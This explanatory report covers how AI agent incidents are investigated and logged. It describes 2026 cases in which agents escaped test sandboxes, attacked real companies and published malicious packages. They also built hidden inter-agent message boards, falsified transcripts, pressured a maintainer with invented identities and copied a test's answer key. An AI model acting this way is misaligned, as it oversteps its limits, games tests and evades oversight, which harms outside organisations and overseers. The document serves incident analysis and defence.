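# Investigating AI incidents when the cause is not understood

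## What has to be explained after an AI incident

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms people's health, critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) gives this definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and much later work borrows it. The OECD calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm a hazard. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) adds that near misses are also worth studying.

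The definition depends on harm and the involvement of an AI system, so an event can qualify as an incident before anyone knows its cause. The investigator has to find the cause, which is hardest when the system is an AI agent. A small invented case will introduce the vocabulary.

### An agent deletes a table

Suppose an employee asks an agent to tidy the database that holds a shop's records by removing tables that nobody uses. An agent is an AI model run in a loop with tools, so that its output causes actions. The model itself only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, supplies its instructions, finds requests for actions in its text, carries them out and returns the results. A request and its result together are called a tool call.

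The agent's first tool call lists the tables in the database, and the next few open some of them and count the rows. Between calls, the model writes a few lines of reasoning, called its chain of thought. According to these lines, one table has "old" in its name, has gained no rows for a year and looks like a leftover copy. The agent deletes that table with another tool call and reports that the database is tidy. The next morning the shop cannot issue refunds, because the refund program used the deleted table to look up past orders.

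The shop had meant for the agent to work on a copy of the data inside a sandbox, a computing environment isolated from other systems and the internet, but someone had put the address of the live database into a configuration file.

The transcript is the record the harness stored of the instructions, reasoning text, tool calls and results. It shows what passed between the model and the harness, which may differ from what happened to the database. Anthropic's testing guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, separates the transcript from the outcome for this reason. A booking agent may end by reporting that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database.

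The last term is checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's weights at one moment in its training. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model produces. The shop's supplier may replace the checkpoint with a newer one the following week, and the shop would then be unable to query the model that deleted the table.

### Three separate questions

When the shop's owner asks what happened, the question has three parts.

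- **What did the agent do?** The answer is a list of actions: which commands ran, in what order, on which database and with what effect.
- **What made it possible?** Here the answer lies in permissions, software flaws and missing safeguards. The agent's password allowed deletion, the configuration file pointed at live data, and no step asked a person to confirm.
- **Why did the model choose that action?** The candidates are its instructions, its context (everything else it had read by then) and its training. "Tables that nobody uses" is vague. The table's name was misleading. An outsider might have planted text in the database in the hope that the model would treat it as an instruction, a trick known as prompt injection. Or training might have rewarded finished tasks more than questions to the user.

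"Choose" is shorthand for whatever process led to this output instead of another. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) sort an agent's errors into failures of observation, understanding, decision-making and execution, and they warn that these labels do not imply a human-like mental state. In the shop, the agent may never have come across the refund program. It may have come across it without connecting it to the table, made the connection and deleted the table anyway, or requested the deletion of a different table from the one in its plan. The database's own log would contain the same entry in all four cases.

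An investigator can often answer one of these questions without making progress on the others. A case similar to the invented one happened in April 2026 to PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. Its founder, Jeremy Crane, wrote in a post quoted by Cape Argus (2026) that the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had deleted the company's live database and its backups. The deletion took nine seconds and a single request to the hosting provider, Railway. The disruption lasted 30 hours. 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* reports that, according to Crane and Railway, the data has since been restored.

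The conditions that made the deletion possible are also fairly clear. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, Crane emphasized the surrounding systems more than the model's decision. Railway's interface let one request wipe a storage volume without confirmation, the backups were on the same volume as the live data, and access tokens with broad permissions let the agent access the live environment from the test environment.

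The model's reasons for the deletion are harder to establish. When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it listed the safety rules it had broken, in what he called a written confession. This is weak evidence because the model generated the list after the event, in answer to a pointed question, and the list does not explain why the rules had no effect at the time. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, attributes the deletion to a misinterpreted task. However, this explanation comes from a summary marked as AI-generated, and the entry gives no evidence favoring it over any other.

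The gap in the explanation can also be elsewhere. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, brought up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Ezell and colleagues recount that the company traced this to a change in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer attaches to every conversation. This largely explains the output, but not how the change reached the live product. Or suppose that the shop's harness had kept no transcript and that two agents had shared one password. Investigators could see that the password allowed deletion, but they could not establish which agent had used it or what else that agent had changed.

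Sometimes the reasons for an AI system's behavior remain unknown only because someone is withholding the evidence. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let hidden instructions in an email extract private information from the model. Ezell and colleagues note that public advisories describe what happened but omit the details that would show why the assistant complied. It may have mistaken the hidden instructions for the user's request, or distinguished between them and complied anyway. Activity logs and reasoning text might show which of these happened.

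Even a developer with full access to its model may be unable to explain an incident. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its model GPT-4o excessively flattering. The company had the model, the training data and the record of every change, but it could say only that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, "may have played a part" in combination. Similarly, in its technical report on its agents' July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, OpenAI dates the actions and names the software flaws firmly but hedges some of the reasons with "likely" and "believes".

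### Why a model's behaviour resists ordinary debugging

Suppose the shop had used a conventional clean-up script, with a rule that deletes any table that has gained no rows in a year. A programmer finds the rule, sees that it doesn't check whether other programs still read the table, and corrects it. Given the same database, the old version always deletes the table and the corrected version never does. Somebody also wrote the rule for a reason, and the programmer can usually ask them what it was.

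An AI model has no line of code that investigators can identify as the cause of a particular behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, describes how a model learns from examples instead of following hand-written instructions. When the model makes mistakes in training, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections between its internal units, called weights. The finished model has billions or trillions of weights, which nobody wrote and which contain no stated reasons for its behaviour. Information about any one thing is spread across many units, so it is hard to isolate the part responsible for a given behaviour, and researchers often cannot trace how a particular input led to a particular output.

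Interpretability researchers try to read these internal workings directly. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, their methods rest on large simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who use them wrongly. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, considers such analysis unlikely to be practical for investigating incidents in the near term. Researchers disagree about how reliable the tools are, and the tools need deep access to models that developers guard as trade secrets. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) are somewhat more hopeful about cases where investigators have the model's weights. Investigators can then look for the training examples behind a behaviour, or compare the weights with an earlier copy known to be good. Dehghantanha and Homayoun would still treat the results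 as indicators, not proof of cause.

The chain of thought can be very informative about why a model acted, since it is in plain language and comes before the action. Ezell and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's models wrote out plans to cheat on a test before cheating on it, but they also caution that the written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action. In the shop's transcript, the remark that the table looked like a leftover copy might be the reason for the deletion, or it might be plausible text that accompanied a deletion caused by something else.

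Chance also affects what an agent does. At each step a language model assigns probabilities to the possible next fragments of text, and the software that runs it usually picks among them at random. A different pick early in a run can lead to a different tool call and, twenty steps later, a different outcome. Anthropic advises testers to repeat each task several times because agents' behaviour varies between runs. This variation weakens an investigator's most natural test, which is to run the agent again. If the shop's agent deletes the table in one run out of fifty, there is about an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) that ten new runs will all leave it intact, and an investigator who stopped there could easily clear the model by mistake.

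Repeating the same request does not guarantee the same input. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that a repeat run may also depend on factors such as the model version, the settings, the documents the system retrieved, the state of its tools and any updates the provider made in the meantime.

Debugging also assumes that some part is broken. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that an incident can arise from the interaction between an agent system's components even when each one performs as expected, under conditions that may never have existed during testing. In the shop's case, the model removed a table that looked unused, the database accepted a valid password, and the harness read its configuration file correctly. Dehghantanha and Homayoun accordingly include among the possible causes a model that works as it should and produces a harmful output without any attack.

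### What the investigation is for

How much an investigation has to explain depends on its purpose. Pustozerova and colleagues observe that the precise goal of incident reporting remains undefined, and people who investigate the same incident often have different goals.

Suspicion is enough to justify containment, which means stopping further harm. The shop should cancel the agent's password as soon as somebody reports a missing table. If the agent turns out not to have been involved, the shop has lost a few hours of tidying.

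Repairing the damage requires more certainty, but only about what the agent did. The shop needs to know exactly which tables and rows the agent changed, including changes nobody has noticed yet. It can restore them all without explaining why the model changed them.

Preventive measures can rest on a probable explanation, or on several at once. A rule that a person must confirm every deletion protects the shop whether the agent overlooked the refund program or disregarded it, and Crane's emphasis on Railway's interface makes sense for the same reason. This is a good argument for fixing permissions first, but the model's reasons still matter. If training left the model with a general tendency to finish tasks regardless of the harm, blocking deletions will not stop it from overwriting a table or emailing the wrong customer.

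Liability, the question of who must pay or who broke a rule, sets the highest standard. Findings have to survive a challenge from someone who wants to defeat them, whether in court, before a regulator or in a contract dispute. Dehghantanha and Homayoun argue that this calls for evidence of proven integrity, reproducible methods and a documented history of who handled what, none of which ordinary debugging requires. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the difficulty of explaining models makes liability harder to assign. The shop can blame the model, the model's developer can blame the harness, and the harness's maker can blame the shop's configuration file. Insurers also have an interest in the answer, and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes estimating risks for insurance policies among the uses of incident information.

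These purposes conflict. Restoring a backup over the damaged database gets the shop's refunds working again but destroys some of the evidence. Employees who expect blame will volunteer less about the configuration file. European aviation law addresses this second conflict by combining a duty to report with non-punitive treatment of the person reporting. Pustozerova and colleagues present this arrangement as a possible model for AI.

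Investigators of AI incidents can borrow from two older disciplines. Digital forensics offers methods for collecting computer evidence before it disappears and for showing that nobody has altered it since, although its standards do not yet describe model weights, prompts or tool-call records in much detail. Accident investigation offers ways to find the causes behind the immediate failure. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that aviation investigators almost always study earlier organisational decisions, such as maintenance schedules and training protocols. Investigators at the shop would likewise want to know who decided that a deletion needed no second person, and how an address for live data got into a test configuration.

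## The 2026 incidents and how they came to light

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's production systems, the computers that run its public service. This is the best documented incident of its kind because both companies and a team of outside researchers investigated it and published their findings. Within three weeks of OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each reported agents acting against outsiders during security tests, and a testing firm reported a milder case involving a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

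### From a stray file to an intrusion

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test that gives each agent software with a specified weakness. The agent has to exploit that weakness and bring back a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI ran the test without the filters that normally block cyberattacks, to measure the most the models could do. Each agent had its own sandbox with no direct internet access, and OpenAI intended the agents to work separately. However, they installed software from a shared server running Artifactory, and many used the same credentials for it.

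OpenAI traces the trouble to training two months earlier. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet from linked files that it could not reach. It tried to get them through Artifactory, failed, and happened to leave a file on the server. On 12 May, another agent that was missing a file deliberately left a note there, asking any agent that had the file to upload it. The next day, more agents found such notes and began adding their own, creating an improvised message board. Their shared credentials already let them write to the server, so they did not need a software flaw to do this.

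By 26 May, agents were exploiting a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, partly by using information from the board. Around the same time, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the board and some of the forbidden internet access.

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run exploited a different flaw, this one in how Artifactory handled credentials, and gained administrator rights. One of them created a permanent user account. On 27 June, a security tool flagged a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to see which succeed. Responders traced the sweep to ExploitGym and saw that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop.

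Late on 4 July, the volume of agent activity caused an Artifactory outage. On 5 July, responders found an unauthorised user account, unauthorised repositories and plug-ins that could run commands, all signs of an administrator-level compromise. The responders took the server offline, kept a copy of its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. By the end of 6 July, OpenAI had blocked the known weak points and reported the credential flaw to JFrog, Artifactory's maker. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

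The message board was back on 8 July. This time the agents wrote their messages into folder names. They also found new ways through Artifactory to the internet. Some of them searched there for material about their tasks and inferred that Hugging Face might host it. On 10 July one agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials exposed in a public dataset and posted them on the board.

The intrusion ran from 11 to 13 July. Agents exploited flaws in the way Hugging Face's servers process uploaded datasets, first to read secrets and then to run their own commands. In under 13 hours they went from one worker, a machine that processes datasets, to administrator-level access in several clusters of machines. By the end they had run code on 41 production workers and downloaded four private code repositories. An unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained for persistence and for collaboration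 between agents, powered most of this activity. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells, played a smaller part.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents posted over 70,000 messages and files on the main board between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them went on to take part in the attack. These figures exclude activity on smaller boards and other channels. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so only a small minority joined the board. Some agents that found the board refused to take part, and one wrote in its chain of thought that the activity was "clearly unethical."

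Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its monitoring system, which uses a language model to separate security signals from daily noise, flagged the compromise. On 16 July the company published *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which attributed the attack to a system of autonomous agents running on an unknown model. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

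On 19 July an alert at OpenAI flagged unusual activity involving Artifactory's credentials. By then agents had also gained administrator control of a cluster in OpenAI's own research network. Responders at first saw no link between the alert and Hugging Face. They made the connection on 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and Hugging Face recognised two of them from its own investigation. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

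### Three investigations

Hugging Face used its own AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker. On 27 July it published a technical timeline, which Fortune (2026) describes as a 23-page report that OpenAI contributed to.

OpenAI had the agents' transcripts and its own server records, and brought in outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. It published its technical report on 26 August with a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

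METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, carried out the third investigation with the AI safety group Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI's offices, on terms that let OpenAI redact non-public information. They worked from the messages on the board and about 1,300 transcripts, parts of which the agents had falsified. There was so much material that they left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their report appeared on the same day as OpenAI's.

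A fourth body of evidence comes from files the agents left in public view. The security firm HiddenLayer found two public repositories that the agents had used to pass material along, and retrieved 510 of the 547 objects it catalogued there. These included the agents' tools, the output of their commands and data they had taken.

The account of the attack therefore rests on records from several parties, who could check one another on many points. But almost all the information about what OpenAI's staff knew in May, June and early July, and how they handled the early warnings, comes from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues concentrated on 7 to 13 July, and their remit excluded the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's investigation process. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

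### Warnings that OpenAI did not connect

Even by OpenAI's own account, its staff saw signs of the agents' activity three times before the intrusion: in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July.

An internal team had seen an agent using the message board in May, and responders identified the board on 27 June. But OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July did not know of the board or understand what the communication between agents meant. The company says it is still reviewing the practices that led to this. It plans clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart, which suggests that it sees the gap there.

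The alert of 27 June was also easy to misread. A port sweep would be alarming on an office network, but ExploitGym instructs agents to attack software, so hostile-looking activity may have seemed to show only that the test was working. This is a guess, because OpenAI's entry for that day gives the advice to continue but not the reasoning. The guess fits the experience of Irregular, a firm that builds security tests for AI developers. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that existing monitoring tools flag most of the attacks a model is supposed to make in such a test, which makes the few improper ones hard to pick out.

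On 5 July the responders recognised a serious compromise and treated it as a security breach. They found and closed the routes that had made it possible. Rebuilding the server also wiped the message board, but only as a side effect. The evaluations then resumed with the same models, which had a new board running about a day later. According to OpenAI, the research agents that built this second board had been in training while the first board and the unintended internet access existed. Repairing the server could not undo anything they had learned in that period.

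OpenAI already had a tool that might have caught this. It monitored the chain of thought in many training runs and in most internal use of coding agents, but not in these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. The system it had in July may not have done as well, because OpenAI has since used the incident to make it better at recognising this kind of behaviour.

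The last missed chance to connect the incidents came on 16 July, when Hugging Face announced that it had found a swarm of agents that seemed to run on a harness for security research. Eleven days earlier, OpenAI had found its own security-testing agents in control of one of its servers. The resemblance is striking in hindsight, but at the time Hugging Face suspected either a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an openly available model without restrictions, neither of which pointed to a developer's internal test. OpenAI now accepts that some of the early signals should have led to an earlier response.

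### Anthropic and Irregular

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began a search for incidents, reviewing 141,006 past evaluation runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. It identified three by the next day, the earliest from April, and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. By the time of publication it had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

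All three incidents happened in test environments from Irregular. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open.

- **Claude Opus 4.7** had a fictional target that shared its name with a real website. In four runs it attacked the real company, and it obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of live data. In all four its reasoning eventually identified the system as real, and it carried on.
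- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for the programming language Python. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials Claude then used to get further in.
- **An internal research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

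Anthropic attributed the incidents to a misconfiguration that arose from a misunderstanding with its partner. It judged them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, which is how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. As evidence, it described each incident with short extracts from the models' reasoning, and it later released the full Mythos 5 transcript.

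In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident in a set that its first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third-party systems in January. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. It reported these findings in an assessment published in September, where it also withdrew its earlier claim that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It had relied too heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. Anthropic now also identifies two faults in the models: biased reasoning, which discounted evidence that the targets were real, and recklessness in pursuit of the task.

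Irregular puts more weight on the test environment. Its engineers chose a company name they believed was fictional, and their checks missed the real domain. The firm says such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. It also says the case shows nothing notable about any particular model, because the real site was poorly secured and most leading models could easily have exploited it. This is a reasonable point about capability, but it doesn't explain why a model whose instructions gave the target's internal addresses went after an outside one.

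### Meta and Moonshot

Meta's case reached the public through the press. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, cited unnamed sources who said the company's Muse Spark 1.1 model had breached another company and changed that company's internal systems. Meta confirmed the breach on 5 August. A spokesperson quoted by Willison (2026) blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular that had inadvertently given the model internet access. The quoted statement includes no transcript, count of runs or account of how Meta discovered the breach. On 7 August, Blunt Rochester (2026), a US senator, wrote to Meta's chief executive asking about the company's containment, its anomaly detection and its decision to reduce safeguards during testing.

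Irregular says that every disclosure by its customers after 30 July concerns the same issue that Anthropic first reported, and that the issue came from a single test scenario. If so, Meta's case was not a separate containment failure, and counting the affected companies would overstate the number of test environments that leaked. It would also mean that models from two developers, given much the same opportunity, both attacked the outside company. However, Anthropic's three original incidents occurred in three different scenarios, and Irregular's statement deals mainly with the first.

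An outside tester, the US firm Frontier Security, brought the Moonshot case to light. It was testing the defensive skills of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in a sandbox whose outgoing internet connection had been left open by mistake. The Next Web (2026) reports that the model got online, copied the test's answer key from the code-hosting site GitHub and read the solutions. The model did not attack anyone. The evidence is the tester's own account of the run, and Moonshot did not immediately respond to a request for comment from Reuters.

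eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* quotes Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, as saying that the firm found a leak in the sandbox and also found that Kimi took advantage of it. Singer inferred that Kimi lacks the internal guardrails that other models have. The run alone cannot establish that without a comparison with other models in the same leaky sandbox, and the Claude incidents are a reason to doubt that all of them would have refrained from exploiting the leak.

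### The AI Security Institute

AISI, a UK government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident while the companies were investigating theirs. On 28 July its security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff checked the agent's activity and found that it had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub. They ended all the runs within an hour of the alert.

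AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, covers 122 runs across seven models. In 10 of those runs, AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of these, and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities and used them to press a project's maintainer to accept its malicious code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

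The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. It lists several factors behind the behaviour, including the agents' persistence, the difficulty of the task and the lack of any explicit instruction about what they must not do online. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could solve the task only by going beyond its intended scope. AISI adds that this does not fully explain what happened, because agents in other runs acted the same way even though they had all the instructions they needed. It backed the summary with a 35-page technical report.

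### Does "misconfiguration" explain them?

News coverage often attributed these events to a common cause. For example, Engadget's *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment* describes Kimi as exploiting a misconfiguration, similar to what happened with Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

This explanation of how the models got access fits the Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot cases, where someone had left a connection open by mistake. It does not fit the AISI case, because AISI opened the connection deliberately. It also fits OpenAI's case poorly. The shared credentials and the server's own internet connection were design weaknesses, but OpenAI had chosen both, and the agents got out by exploiting previously unknown flaws.

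Misconfiguration does not fully explain the models' behaviour. The best argument for it is that Claude was told in its prompts that there was no internet, which gave it some reason to treat any company it found as part of the exercise. This may well explain the early steps of those runs, but not why Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising a real company. Anthropic also re-ran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that the environment was real. The model still took offensive actions, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

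The frequencies also suggest that internet access only partly explains the incidents. In Anthropic's first review, 6 of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500, led to an attack on a real organisation. At AISI, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 9 of its 43 runs, a rate thousands of times higher, even though internet access was available, or at least possible, in both sets of runs. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because the tasks and the mix of models differed, and some of AISI's agents reused accounts and instructions that earlier agents had left online.

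Faulty tasks, a different kind of misconfiguration, do help to explain the behaviour. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. An agent that cannot succeed by the intended route has more reason to look for another. Still, most of the agents OpenAI launched never joined the board, and AISI saw the same behaviour in runs where the task was not faulty.

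Anthropic believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented its incidents. This is probably right, since its models used a connection that was already there. OpenAI's agents had no such connection and had to break through a barrier to reach the internet. They did so again in July, after the company had repaired the barrier.

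## What to log and how to make changes to the log detectable

An investigator depends on what the software recorded at the time. In July 2026 Anthropic found three incidents within a day because it still had the transcripts of old evaluation runs to search. Pustozerova and colleagues note that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI accepts that nobody can reconstruct an incident purely in retrospect. Somebody therefore has to decide what to log before knowing what will go wrong, and has to protect the log from anyone who might later try to change it, including the agent.

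### The flight recorder as a model

*The case for an ethical black box* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2017) argued that every robot and autonomous system should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. The device would continuously record sensor data and relevant internal status, because investigators would otherwise struggle to discover how and why the system had caused an accident. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a draft open standard covering sensor readings, commands to the robot's moving parts, and control decisions.

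The same group tested the recorder in staged accidents. In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024), volunteers acted out an accident involving a wearable robotic frame. Other volunteers then interviewed the wearer and the witnesses, and considered their testimony alongside data from the recorder, which was never meant to replace witnesses.

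A recorder for an agent can preserve everything the model read and wrote, but it can't be expected to show exactly why the model made a wrong decision. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) describes robots with an "ethical governor", a component that does the robot's ethical reasoning, and predicts that a record of the governor's successive states would let an investigator discover exactly why the robot made a wrong decision. This is plausible for a component that works through explicit rules. A language model has no such component, and the nearest substitute is its chain of thought, which is a less reliable guide to how it reached a decision.

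### What to record for an agent

Ezell and colleagues list the information that would help an investigator test for each kind of cause they consider. Pustozerova and colleagues, drawing on 23 experts, add items that matter when someone may have attacked the agent: reads and writes to its memory, the chain of delegation behind each task, and messages between agents. The table applies the main items from both lists to the shop whose agent deleted a database table.

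| Item | What to record | What stays open without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model and settings | Exact model version, harness version, sampling settings | Whether a recent update changed the behaviour |
| Context | Everything the model had received by each step, including retrieved documents and memory | Whether planted or misleading text led to the deletion |
| Reasoning | All the text the model wrote before acting | Whether its plan named the table it deleted |
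| Tool call | The exact command, the reply and any error | Whether the agent requested this table or another one |
| Identity | The account used, its permissions, and the person or agent behind the request | Which of two agents made the change |
| Approval | Who approved, when, and what they saw | Whether anyone agreed to this particular deletion |
| Time | Clock time and a running number for each entry | Whether the deletion came before or after a change to the configuration |

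A product name such as "the latest version" can refer to different checkpoints in different weeks, so the log should include the identifier of the model that answered. The sampling settings include the temperature, which controls how often the software picks a less likely continuation, and the seed, the number that starts the random picking. Ezell and colleagues also ask developers to keep a change log for each new version, covering its training data, feedback and learning methods, and any changes to the harness.

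Context is probably the easiest item to lose. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that manipulated context may exist only briefly, before or during the run. A web page can change an hour after the agent reads it. If a source has numbered versions, logging the version number is enough, but the log should hold a full copy of anything without versions and anything the agent can write to. Many harnesses shorten a long context by summarising or dropping older material, so the log has to hold the input as the model received it, which may differ from the conversation the user saw.

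For the same reason, Ezell and colleagues want separate records of what goes into and out of each component. Suppose the shop's database had warned that another program still used the table, but the harness had cut the reply to its first line, which didn't include the warning. An investigator who had only a log of the database's replies might conclude that the model had ignored the warning, but a record of the model's input would show that the warning never reached it.

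Tool records should include the exchange itself and the tool's state before and after the call. Ezell and colleagues give the example of the contents of a shopping cart. When an agent operates a browser, the raw record may be a click at a certain position on the screen. Pustozerova and colleagues use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between that record and a meaningful description such as "clicked the approve button", and they want the meaningful description in the report.

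If a server log records only the credential used, investigators can't tell apart agents that share it, as many of OpenAI's agents did on the Artifactory server. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend recording the identity behind every tool call, whether the agent acted with a user's permissions or its own, and the authentication tokens it used. It would be safer to log a token's fingerprint than the token itself, because an intruder who read the log could use any tokens that still worked.

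Approvals raise a similar problem, because they may not happen as designed. Pustozerova and colleagues distinguish an agent's theoretical autonomy from the autonomy it exercised at the time of the incident. The shop's harness might require a person to confirm each deletion, but if an employee had switched the confirmations off, only a record from the run itself would show it.

If the harness logs a call only after it finishes, a call that crashes the machine leaves no entry. Logging the request before execution and the result afterwards preserves a record of the call, and a request without a result is evidence that the call didn't finish.

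OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises how software reports on its own operation, publishes conventions for generative AI that give much of this a common format. In late 2025, the conventions included named fields for the model requested, the model that answered, the temperature, the seed, the agent, and each tool call with its arguments and result. The conventions arrange these records as a trace, a tree of timed steps in which each step points to the one that started it, so an investigator can follow a task from one agent to the next.

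The conventions help engineers find slow or failing steps, but an investigator needs more information. Their recommended default was not to capture instructions, messages and tool contents, because of size and privacy. An organisation that keeps the defaults therefore records that a call happened and how long it took, but not the model's input. The conventions also had no dedicated fields for human approvals or an agent's permissions. Many tracing systems keep only a sample of traces to save money. A sample is enough to measure average speed, but the discarded traces may include the one an investigator needs.

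### Chaining the entries together

A complete log is of little use if an intruder can edit it unnoticed. The basic protection uses a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same input always gives the same hash, and with a good function it is infeasible to find two inputs that share one. A hash chain applies the function to each log entry together with the hash before it:

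h_i = H(h_{i−1} ‖ m_i)

Here m_i is entry number i, H is the hash function, ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end, and h_0 is an agreed starting value. Each hash therefore depends on every entry up to that point.

This example uses four entries from the shop's log. Somebody later changes the second from "delete" to "count rows in". The four-character hashes are invented, and real ones are much longer.

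| i | Entry | Hash stored at the time | Hash recomputed after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | List the tables | a41c | a41c |
| 2 | Delete orders_old | 7e09 | d352 |
| 3 | Database replies: done | 19bf | 60aa |
| 4 | Report: the database is tidy | c8d7 | 2f31 |

If the intruder changes only the text of entry 2, a checker who recomputes its hash gets d352 where the log has 7e09. If the intruder also replaces that hash, the mismatch moves to entry 3, whose stored hash was computed from 7e09. To remove the mismatch, the intruder has to replace every hash from entry 2 to the end.

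Anyone can compute a hash, so an intruder who changes an entry can recompute the rest of the chain in seconds. The rewritten log is then consistent, and a checker who has nothing else to compare it with will accept it. A copy of the latest hash, kept where the intruder cannot reach it, makes the change detectable. If the shop had emailed c8d7 to its accountant that evening, the rewritten chain, which ends in 2f31, would not match. The copy can reveal a change to any entry up to that point, but it cannot show which entry changed or restore the original text.

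An intruder can also remove entries from the end of a chain without breaking it. If the intruder removes entries 3 and 4, the first two still form a valid chain ending in 7e09. The accountant's copy would expose this too, but not the removal of entries written after that evening's email.

### Keys that change with every entry

A message authentication code, or MAC, is a short tag that only someone with the right secret key can compute. Adding MACs to the log stops an intruder who doesn't have the key from recomputing the chain. But the machine that writes the log needs the key, so an intruder who takes over that machine can produce valid tags for any version of the log.

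Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey solved part of this problem in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999) by changing the key after every entry. Leaving out some details, their scheme works like this:

1. The logging machine and a trusted server agree on a first key, A_1, and the server keeps a copy.
2. For entry i, the machine extends the hash chain and tags the new hash with the current key: t_i = MAC(A_i, h_i).
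3. It computes the next key by hashing the current one, A_{i+1} = H(A_i), and then erases A_i.

Hashes are infeasible to reverse, so a later key does not reveal an earlier one. Suppose an intruder takes over the shop's machine just after entry 3, when it holds A_4. Changing entry 2 would change the hashes of entries 2 and 3, and the intruder would need A_2 and A_3 to make new tags, but the machine no longer has either key. The server can still derive every key from A_1 and check every tag. Schneier and Kelsey also encrypt each entry with a key derived from the current one, so an intruder cannot read the earlier entries either.

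This protection covers only what the machine wrote before the compromise. From entry 4 onwards, the intruder can write anything and tag it correctly. The method suits a break-in from outside, where the first suspicious steps reach the log before the intruder gains control. It is much weaker against an agent that has administrator rights on the logging machine from the start, because no entries were written before the agent had control.

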